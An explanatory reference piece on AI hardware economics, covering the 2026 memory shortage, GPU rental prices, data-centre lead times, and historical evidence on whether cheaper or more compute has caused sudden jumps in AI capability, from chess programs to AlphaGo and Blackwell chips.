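Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of most computers, and manufacturers also stack it to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, but the decline was much slower after 2010. One dataset shows the price falling 15% a year after 2010, and another shows 12%. At those rates, a tenfold fall would take 14 to 18.5 years. The two datasets may share sources, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

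AI chips need memory that is fast as well as large. To produce a token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes. OpenAI's Jalapeño reads memory at 15.4 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters once takes 6.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.2 milliseconds on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A chip with both of these speeds, serving one user, would spend about 97% of its time waiting for memory, and faster arithmetic circuits would make almost no difference.

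Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But the chip also has to keep and read the stored results of every conversation, which take up more memory as conversations get longer.

Recent systems have eased this bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure takes account of memory and the connections between chips.

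Moving data also limits the size of training runs. When developers spread a run over more chips, each chip does less work between exchanges of data, so communication takes up more of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, this becomes a serious constraint above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Training runs growing 5-fold a year from 10²⁷ operations would reach that size in under two years. Developers might avoid the problem by processing many more examples between model updates.

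### What buyers paid in 2026

DRAM prices rose steeply in 2026. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and forecast a 20% rise in the fourth (IT之家, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*). Together, these increases would triple prices in nine months. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower fourth-quarter forecast of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM, which would make the total slightly less than threefold. At the rate of progress since 2010, undoing a threefold increase would take about seven to nine years.

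HBM prices are harder to establish because manufacturers sell it under confidential contracts. The published figures are analysts' estimates, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* explains. TrendForce expects the newest type to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, a chip with 300 gigabytes would need $7,200 to $13,200 of memory, between a quarter and a half of what a whole H100 cost in 2025.

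Higher memory prices also make spending grow faster than computing power. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with the share going to memory and flash storage rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If so, their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall about 9% in 2027. That seems surprisingly sharp, and it depends on memory prices staying very high.

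Rents for AI chips rose too. The price of a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so each dollar bought 28% less computing. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures cover different kinds of rental, so they don't give an exact yearly increase.

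The table also includes changes since January, based on data published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. It also includes the cloud company Nebius's list prices, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| Nvidia chip | Change in rent since January 2026 | Nebius's hourly price before 1 October | Price from 1 October |
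|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 | +160% | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 | +120% | $7.15 | $8.50 |
| B300 | Not given | $7.85 | $9.50 |

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so scarce memory might explain why its rental price rose so much more than the H100's. But Nebius raised its prices for the two chips by similar percentages, which suggests the 160% figure may not represent the whole market.

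Customers who kept renting the same chip paid more for each unit of computation. Nebius's H100 customers got 14% less computing per dollar from October. By Dally's figures, a B200 performs about 2.5 times as many bit-operations per second as an H100. A customer who moved from an H100 at the old price to a B200 at the new one got about 13% more bit-operations per dollar, if both chips ran at peak speed.

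The effect on companies that buy chips is less clear. Epoch AI still puts growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year, but the underlying sales data end in 2025, before most of these increases. Companies that already owned chips gained, because they could rent them out for more.

Large buyers of memory had some protection from price rises, because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Consumers had less protection, and Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that personal computers would cost 17% more in 2026.

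Shortages can also make chips worse in ways that price-performance figures don't measure. IT之家 reports that Nvidia was considering putting a third less high-bandwidth memory in each of its planned Rubin Ultra chips. The same supply of memory would then be enough for 50% more chips. Peak speed per dollar might not change, but each chip would hold a smaller model or serve fewer users.

### How long could the shortage last?

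SK Hynix, the leading maker of HBM, expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Its chief executive told Reuters that 2027 would be the industry's worst year for supply, according to CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*.

Memory supply responds slowly to demand because manufacturers need to build new factories. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said that the supply of silicon wafers was more than 20% below demand and that adding more takes at least four to five years. Manufacturers had also moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which made ordinary DRAM scarce. TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* describes a South Korean plan to double the country's memory production capacity within five years, or about 15% a year. Sales of AI computing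 power have been growing much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

SK Hynix benefits if customers believe the shortage will last, because they then have more reason to sign long-term agreements. Such agreements already cover over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). But buyers who commit for that long presumably expect supply to stay tight too.

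Independent forecasts are less extreme. The bank UBS expected DRAM to remain scarce until at least the second quarter of 2028. In TrendForce's main scenario (reported in UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*), contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, as new factories open and server shipments grow more slowly. Prices could start falling in late 2027 if data-centre companies cut their investment or the United States tightens its export controls. The shortage might therefore end because demand for AI hardware weakens, in which case cheaper memory wouldn't mean faster growth in computing.

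### Longer waits for larger clusters

Computing could also grow more slowly because larger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, at different levels of investment in computing.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
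| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the length of a project. Investors don't know whether AI will earn enough to justify a project a thousand times larger, so they prefer to expand in stages and see how each one pays off. Longer projects slow growth because investors wait longer between stages.

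OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing hardware at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. An extra year of lead time per tenfold increase would by itself add only about two years. The delay comes to five years if each 2.2-fold step takes a year plus all the extra lead time built up so far.

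Developers can sometimes build data centres much faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but in November 2026 it projected that Hyperion would reach the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Developers could also keep increasing the computing used in training runs for a year or two after growth in their total computing slows, by moving chips from other work.

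### What slower growth would do to AI

Whitfill and colleagues tried to put numbers on the effect. In their model, compute raises AI's time horizon both through training and through the experiments that improve algorithms. In the long run, this gives

growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm. By their figures, a 1% rise in training compute raises the time horizon by 0.454% (ε = 0.454), and algorithmic efficiency grows 0.95 times as fast as experimental compute (r = 0.95). Together, these figures imply that the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If growth in compute halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

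The prediction requires ε to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They had to estimate many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, so this is limited evidence that ε is constant.

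One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer still, and week-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

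These delays could also be overestimates. The model leaves out research labour, so AI in the model can't speed up its own development without more hardware. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. A rapidly growing number of AI researchers could make a much bigger difference. The forecast also starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but recent progress has been faster. If AI can complete month-long tasks before 2028, the slowdown will come too late to delay that milestone.

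The forecast also assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate, an assumption that matters more as spending growth slows. Suppose that in the 2030s spending grows 20% a year and operations per dollar grow 40%, so compute grows 68%. If physical limits or shortages stopped hardware from getting cheaper, compute would grow only 20% a year, and in this model the time horizon would grow about a third as fast.

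## Have past changes in hardware made AI jump?

No past change in hardware has clearly caused a sudden jump in AI capability. Chess programs improved steadily for decades as computers got faster, and the best-known breakthrough in image recognition was only a few years ahead of its trend. The Go program AlphaGo is the strongest candidate for such a jump, but its developer used far more hardware than earlier teams had. This history is limited evidence, because it includes no case in which most AI developers suddenly got much cheaper computing.

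### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it arrives:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new version now scores 800. At the old rate, those 200 units of progress would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

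The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so if a technology makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its old trend, that does not count as a jump.

The result depends heavily on the past rate of progress, which researchers have to choose. AI Impacts treated each trend as linear or exponential unless it was clearly something else, and averaged progress over whatever earlier period seemed relevant, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For example, the steamship Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier data better.

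AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value stands out from it.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of them (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused these jumps. One was the atomic bomb, which raised the power of explosives from about twice that of TNT, pound for pound, to about 4,500 times.

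The 32% is at most a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump. The researchers started with about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress and looked for measures likely to show it, so they would have found fewer jumps in trends picked at random. Some of the trends also cover thousands of years, and the chance of a large, robust jump in a trend was only about 0.1% per year, or 1% per decade. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some jumps because they studied some trends only briefly.

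Jumps were common in measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship, which may not be what a product's makers most wanted to improve. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. Most AI benchmarks are closer to those six, though six trends are too few to prove much.

A technology's capabilities can also jump without a sudden change in its cost. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that atomic bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power.

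Some jumps came from gradual progress. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then they were fast enough that the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. This would have surprised a forecaster who tracked only the speed of crossings, but tracking the range of aeroplanes too might have let them anticipate it.

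Grace also found that the pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Chess programs and faster computers

Chess has one of the longest records of any AI task. Programs get Elo ratings based on their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top program on a list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association from 1984 to 2018. No program in those years was as much as ten years ahead of the trend. The most notable jump, in 2008, was four years ahead of it. AI Impacts had earlier estimated a slightly larger jump at a slightly earlier date.

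Hardware caused part of the 2008 jump, but only because the test changed. The association tests programs on standard computers, and around that time it moved some programs to a machine with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place at the same time.

Grace's 2013 report on algorithmic progress separated the two effects. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which is roughly how much larger the jump was on this list than on two others that had not changed their computers. At her estimate of 50 points a year, the new machine was equivalent to a little over two years of progress. But computers on sale had been improving gradually, and only the association's test machine had improved in a single step.

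The Swedish list leaves out the most famous chess machine, IBM's Deep Blue, because purpose-built hardware can't compete on a standard computer. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 specialised processors and could examine 200 million positions a second. When planning the machine, IBM's team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found a similar figure in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each used, and a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 376 points. Hardware alone could cause a jump that large only if computing power suddenly rose about 36-fold.

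These data can't show whether Deep Blue's special chips produced a smaller jump. Programs' ratings were typically about 180 points above or below what their computing power predicted. That difference equals nearly five years of average progress, so a jump of a few years could easily go undetected.

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. That probably exaggerates the effect of hardware, since chess software improved over the same decades and a simple regression attributes those gains to hardware. Their paper cites a study that found a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, several years before Deep Blue and with far less computing power. Grace's estimate that hardware provided about half of the improvement seems more realistic.

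### AlexNet and the arrival of GPUs

ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, got 16.4% of the labels wrong. Every other team in the contest's first three years got at least 25% wrong.

AlexNet is often described as the start of modern AI, but by the usual measure its jump was modest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three estimates of its size:

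| Scale | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 6 years |

AI Impacts prefers the last two scales. On the first scale, cutting errors from 50% to 49% counts as much as cutting them from 2% to 1%, although the second cut halves the number of mistakes and is probably much harder.

None of the three estimates is reliable, because the contest had run only twice before and the "past rate" is just the improvement from 2010 to 2011. If that improvement had been half as large, the same result from AlexNet would count as a jump of 7, 9 or 13 years. The data are consistent with either a substantial jump or an unremarkable one.

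The jump is also hard to attribute to a sudden change in hardware, because researchers had been using GPUs for years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier examples. In 2005 researchers described how useful GPUs could be for large machine-learning models, and by 2006 others had used them to train convolutional networks, the same type of network as AlexNet. By 2009, Raina and colleagues had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters. Before AlexNet, deep networks had set records in reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs.

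GPUs may well have been necessary for AlexNet, since they made it practical to train such a large network. But researchers first used GPUs for neural networks at least six years before AlexNet, and they needed that time to learn what to do with the hardware. The improvement also looks more sudden in the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, than it would in a longer record.

### How much of AlphaGo's lead was hardware?

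In 2015 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. A few months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. The president of the British Go Association called the first victory a "large, sudden jump in strength".

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that most Go researchers outside DeepMind also had not expected a champion-level program so soon.

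According to Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts has not measured this jump, although it once named Go as a particularly important case to check, using ratings adjusted for hardware. That adjustment is the main point of dispute.

Just before the match with Lee, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a fair comparison has to allow for AlphaGo's hardware, data and staff. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on more hardware than any earlier Go program that he could find. The table uses his figures.

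| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Fewer than 48 | None | Slightly below the smallest AlphaGo |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3 | 8 | 64 | Strong amateur (5 dan) |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 | About 2,200 Elo |
| AlphaGo, standard single machine | 48 | 8 | Well above earlier programs |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | Well over 3,000 Elo |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo from the level of a good amateur to that of a professional. On the smallest machine, it was barely better than its rivals. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

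Thompson and colleagues' data on Go support the idea that hardware could make this much difference. Across 104 results, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points. The largest AlphaGo had 40 times as many CPUs and 280 times as many GPUs as the smallest, which would predict a gain of roughly 400 to 600 points. The actual gain was over 800. Go programs had been improving by about 84 points a year, so if the two rating scales are comparable, the actual gain equals almost ten years of progress.

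But the huge cluster of machines added only around 200 points to AlphaGo's strength, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Most of the gain must therefore have come from adding hardware within a single machine, which had at most eight GPUs. Other teams could afford that many, and Facebook's program had 64. Facebook used fewer CPUs, so the comparison isn't exact, but AlphaGo's standard version seems to have been well ahead without using an extraordinary amount of hardware during play.

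Brundage also questioned whether AlphaGo's victory came so far ahead of schedule. In the months before it, Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks, and another program, Zen, had also improved, reportedly because its developer added neural networks. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would surpass people in four years, which was off by only a year. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years early compared with what small teams with small computers would have achieved, but he doubted that it was early compared with a trend that accounted for DeepMind's resources.

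Yudkowsky took the opposite view. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo added very little new technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Most of its components already existed, but the performance of earlier programs with those components did not rise smoothly to AlphaGo's level. If he is right, a forecaster who saw only gradual progress in methods and hardware could still have missed a sudden gain in performance.

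He made a stronger case in 2017, when DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he stressed that it ran on just four of Google's TPUs and had become superhuman after three days. Its strength is hard to attribute to a big cluster, because it played better than earlier versions on far less hardware.

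The four TPUs were only for playing, however. Training cost much more because the program had to play millions of games against itself, and one estimate cited by Sevilla and colleagues puts the cost at $35 million. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, DeepMind had access to thousands of TPUs, and nobody had tried earlier Go systems at nearly that scale. So Brundage's point about hardware applies to AlphaGo Zero too, except that most of the computation happened before the match. Yudkowsky conceded that other laboratories might have been unable to build such a program because they lacked TPUs, but he thought DeepMind's expertise could equally be the reason.

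The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky for years, replied on his blog Overcoming Bias that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference to one product. But he argued that such large steps are rare, and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones. On this view, AlphaGo could be a real jump in Go but only weak evidence about AI as a whole.

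Performance at Go rose abruptly, as Yudkowsky says, but nobody has shown how much of the rise would remain on equal hardware, as Brundage points out. Neither point implies that cheaper hardware caused the jump, because Google had designed a new chip but was also willing to spend far more on a board game than anyone had before.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. They attribute a factor of 100 to better processors and a factor of 75 to the use of more processors. These figures are approximate because AlphaGo ran on several kinds of chip that are hard to compare.

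### When training compute broke its trend

Sevilla and colleagues looked for similar breaks in the computation used to train AI. They estimated training compute for 123 notable systems released between 1952 and 2022 and found two changes.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21 months |
| 2010–2022 | Ordinary scale | 5.7 months |
| Late 2015–2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 months |

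The first was a change in growth rate, with no visible jump. Training compute began to grow much faster around 2010, but the early systems on the new trend were still close to the old one. The result is nearly the same whether the new period starts in 2010 or in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

Cheaper computing can account for the growth in training compute before 2010, but not for most of the growth since. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year. By Nordhaus's figures, a dollar bought about 1.45 times as much computing each year until 1980, and 1.9 times as much after that, so researchers could have kept up with the trend on a constant budget. After 2010, training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data on GPUs from 2006 to 2021 show performance per dollar growing only 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper GPUs account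 for about 19% of the growth in compute after 2010.

The switch from CPUs to GPUs gave researchers an extra gain that this 19% leaves out. At the rate Sevilla and colleagues found, training compute grew about 40-million-fold in the 12 years after 2010. Even if the switch had made computing ten times cheaper overnight, that would account for only 13% of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Developers must have provided most of the rest by using more chips for longer.

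The second change does look like a jump. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few companies trained models with far more compute than the existing trend predicted, while other systems continued as before. Sevilla and colleagues put the gap at 10 to 100 times in their abstract and at 100 to 1,000 times in their conclusion. Compute was doubling every 5.7 months, so the largest models were about one and a half to five years ahead of the trend. Even the high figure falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, because compute was already growing so fast.

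Sevilla and colleagues attribute this jump to "a drastic departure in funding", not to cheaper hardware. The explanation is plausible, since the models came from large corporations and GPU prices didn't collapse in 2015. Their evidence on cost is weak, though. They cite costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, but also cite a finding that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute. Together, these figures would mean that an operation became 11 times cheaper in three years, which is much faster than any measured trend. More likely, the two cost estimates rest on different assumptions.

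Google's TPU may also have helped. Its first version could only run models, not train them, but a Go program that learns by playing against itself spends most of its time running its model to choose moves, so the chip could still cut the cost of training. Nobody outside Google can say how much of the jump came from the TPU and how much from a bigger budget.

The jump may not be real. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the unusually large models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that matched their selection. Only 16 systems support the separate trend. The data can also be read as a single trend, with very fast growth until 2017 and slower growth afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two trends but say they aren't confident in the distinction.

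### A recent test

The switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips is a more recent test, because it ended a period in which performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar rose 2.2-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025.

Whether this was a jump depends on the baseline. At 6% a year, a 2.2-fold gain would have taken over 13 years, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of about 12 years. But Blackwell was less than two years ahead of the GPU trend from 2006 to 2021. The longer baseline is better because the flat period lasted only about a year and a half, between two generations of chips.

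Epoch AI's capability index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI capability closely followed the price of computing, it would instead have improved slowly until late 2024 and then faster. Epoch AI publishes its price and capability series separately, and the comparison is this reference's own.

The recent acceleration in AI capability seems to have come more from reasoning, a new way of training and using models, than from a new generation of chips. Ho and colleagues date the acceleration to April 2024. The first reasoning models came out that September, and Nvidia first sold the GB200 in the final quarter of the year. Models that don't use reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024.

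The comparison's most serious weakness is that total computing power did not jump, because spending growth slowed as the chips improved. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, compares the year before Blackwell went on sale with the year after.

| Third quarter to third quarter | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
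| 2023 to 2024 | 2.7× | 1.2× | 3.2× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 2.2× | 3.4× |

Developers' combined computing power grew about as much in both years, first because they spent more and then because they bought better chips. We would expect capability to rise steadily if it depends on total computing power and not separately on the price of that power. In 2023, when performance per dollar was almost flat, quarterly sales of computing power were growing even faster, at roughly sixfold a year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

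Chips also take time to affect AI capability. Epoch AI counts them when they are sold, but buyers still have to install them, and developers then have to train and release a model. Some of the models that benefit most from Blackwell may therefore have come out late in 2026 or may still be in development, and any bend in the index would appear only after their release.

Even without a delay, the bend might be too small to see. If every developer had kept its spending plans, a 2.2-fold gain in performance instead of 6% growth would have given each about 2.1 times as much compute. By Ho and colleagues' average estimate of the return to compute, that would improve a model by about 12% of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A one-off gain of that size, spread over a year or more of releases, would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation between models.

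Training methods, data and the amount of computation models use to answer each question all changed in the same period, and any of these changes could have hidden an effect of cheaper chips. Developers may also have used some of the cheaper computing to serve more customers or cut prices, which would not raise the best score.

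## Would a sudden fall in hardware cost make AI jump?

Even a sudden tenfold fall in hardware cost would probably bring AI forward by only a year or two, because developers are already increasing the computation they use so quickly. The effect would be larger if their budgets had stopped growing. Some measures, such as the score on a single task, could still rise abruptly.

### A hardware step in years of progress

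A new chip that provided ten times as much computing per dollar would be 5.8 years ahead of the usual trend, since Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar normally grows 49% a year. But training compute grows 5-fold a year, mostly because developers spend more, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes only 1.4 years. If better algorithms also give a 3-fold gain each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the chip's tenfold gain equals about ten months of normal growth.

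In general,

jump in years = log(size of the step) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| One-off step | Years of price-performance growth (1.49-fold a year) | Years of training compute growth (5-fold) | Years of effective compute growth (15-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 100-fold | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000-fold | 17 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-million-fold | 40 | 10 | 6 |

By AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, a "substantial" jump in training compute would take a step of about ten million.

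Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the conversion should hold for capability too. As a check, Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times more compute would cover about 37% of the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were released 29 months apart. Ten times more compute is therefore worth about 11 months of progress (8 to 13 months across their three model families), which is close to the ten months calculated above.

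The result changes a lot if spending levels off. Training compute would then grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, so a tenfold step would equal the full 5.8 years of growth in training compute, and a 54-fold step would equal ten years. But if algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year, a ten-year jump in effective compute would still need a step of about 3 million-fold.

### How quickly the new chips would spread

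The conversion assumes that developers can get the new hardware at once and in quantity, and that they keep to their planned budgets. It also assumes that the chips can train models as well as run them, and that the whole job, including moving data, runs ten times as fast. Electricity could also be a problem. If the chips cost a tenth as much but use the same energy per operation, a developer that spends its usual budget needs ten times the power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

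Recent chips have spread at very different speeds. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about half of all spending on AI chips in their first four quarters on sale, while Google's TPU v6e made up about 3%. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Suppose a chip with ten times the computing power per dollar appeared in a year when the stock would otherwise have tripled again. By the end of that year, the stock would be about four times as large as it would have been without the new chip if the chip spread like Blackwell, but only about 1.2 times as large if it spread like the TPU v6e. Hardware that needed new kinds of factory would probably spread more like the TPU v6e at first.

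Established suppliers can expand quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Developers also keep using old chips. Epoch AI found that developers continued to train leading models on five chip designs released since 2017 for a median of 3.9 years after release. This delays a jump less than limited production of the new chip does, because new chips soon make up most of the total stock when it is tripling every year.

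If a tenfold gain took two years to spread, training compute would grow about 16-fold a year instead of 5-fold. On a log scale, growth would be 1.7 times as fast for those two years and then return to its old pace. People would probably experience this as an acceleration. The change could be more abrupt if buyers heard of the new chip in advance, put off their purchases and then all ordered together.

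### Bigger brains and bigger models

Some people expect more hardware to have a disproportionate effect because of the difference between humans and other apes. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build cities and develop physics. If brain size explains most of this, modestly increasing the size of an AI system might also hugely increase what it can do. AI Impacts adds that, among people, brain size seems to be correlated with intelligence, and that fairly small differences in intelligence seem to matter a great deal for skills such as devising new physical theories.

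AI Impacts replies that evolution favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, not animals that were good at physics. By that standard, humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. If evolution had selected for science and technology, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have been somewhat worse versions of humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. He argues that chimpanzees did not evolve to make technology or accumulate culture, so we should not be surprised if simple changes would make them much better at both.

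Developers, by contrast, deliberately train AI to be useful, so they should find such changes earlier. The main disagreement is over how reliably they do. If researchers try every simple and powerful change as soon as it becomes possible, progress should be fairly smooth. But if they can overlook one for years, as they did with the right balance between parameters and data, a late discovery could still cause a jump, which cheaper hardware would only make more likely or larger.

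Human success may also depend less on individual brains than on language, which lets people build on what others have learned. If so, comparing brain sizes is little help in predicting how much more capable a larger model would be.

Another reply is that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. AI Impacts made this argument in 2018, and developers have since come to use enormous amounts. Training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes nine times the compute, or about 1.4 years of growth at the current rate. The roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute since 2020 would cover four such triplings. AI has improved enormously over that time, but no single tripling stands out as the equivalent of the step from ape to human. That counts against the brain-size argument, although its supporters could say that the important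 tripling is still to come.

### Thresholds

A small improvement can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. For AI, the obvious candidate for such a threshold is the point at which a system can replace a person.

AI Impacts argues on economic grounds that people put more effort and money into reaching valuable thresholds, and so cross them early. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun would be a hundred times as useful if its bullets travelled faster than 500. Manufacturers would have good reason to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. When they succeeded, bullet speed would jump, but the new gun would be so expensive that value for money would hardly change.

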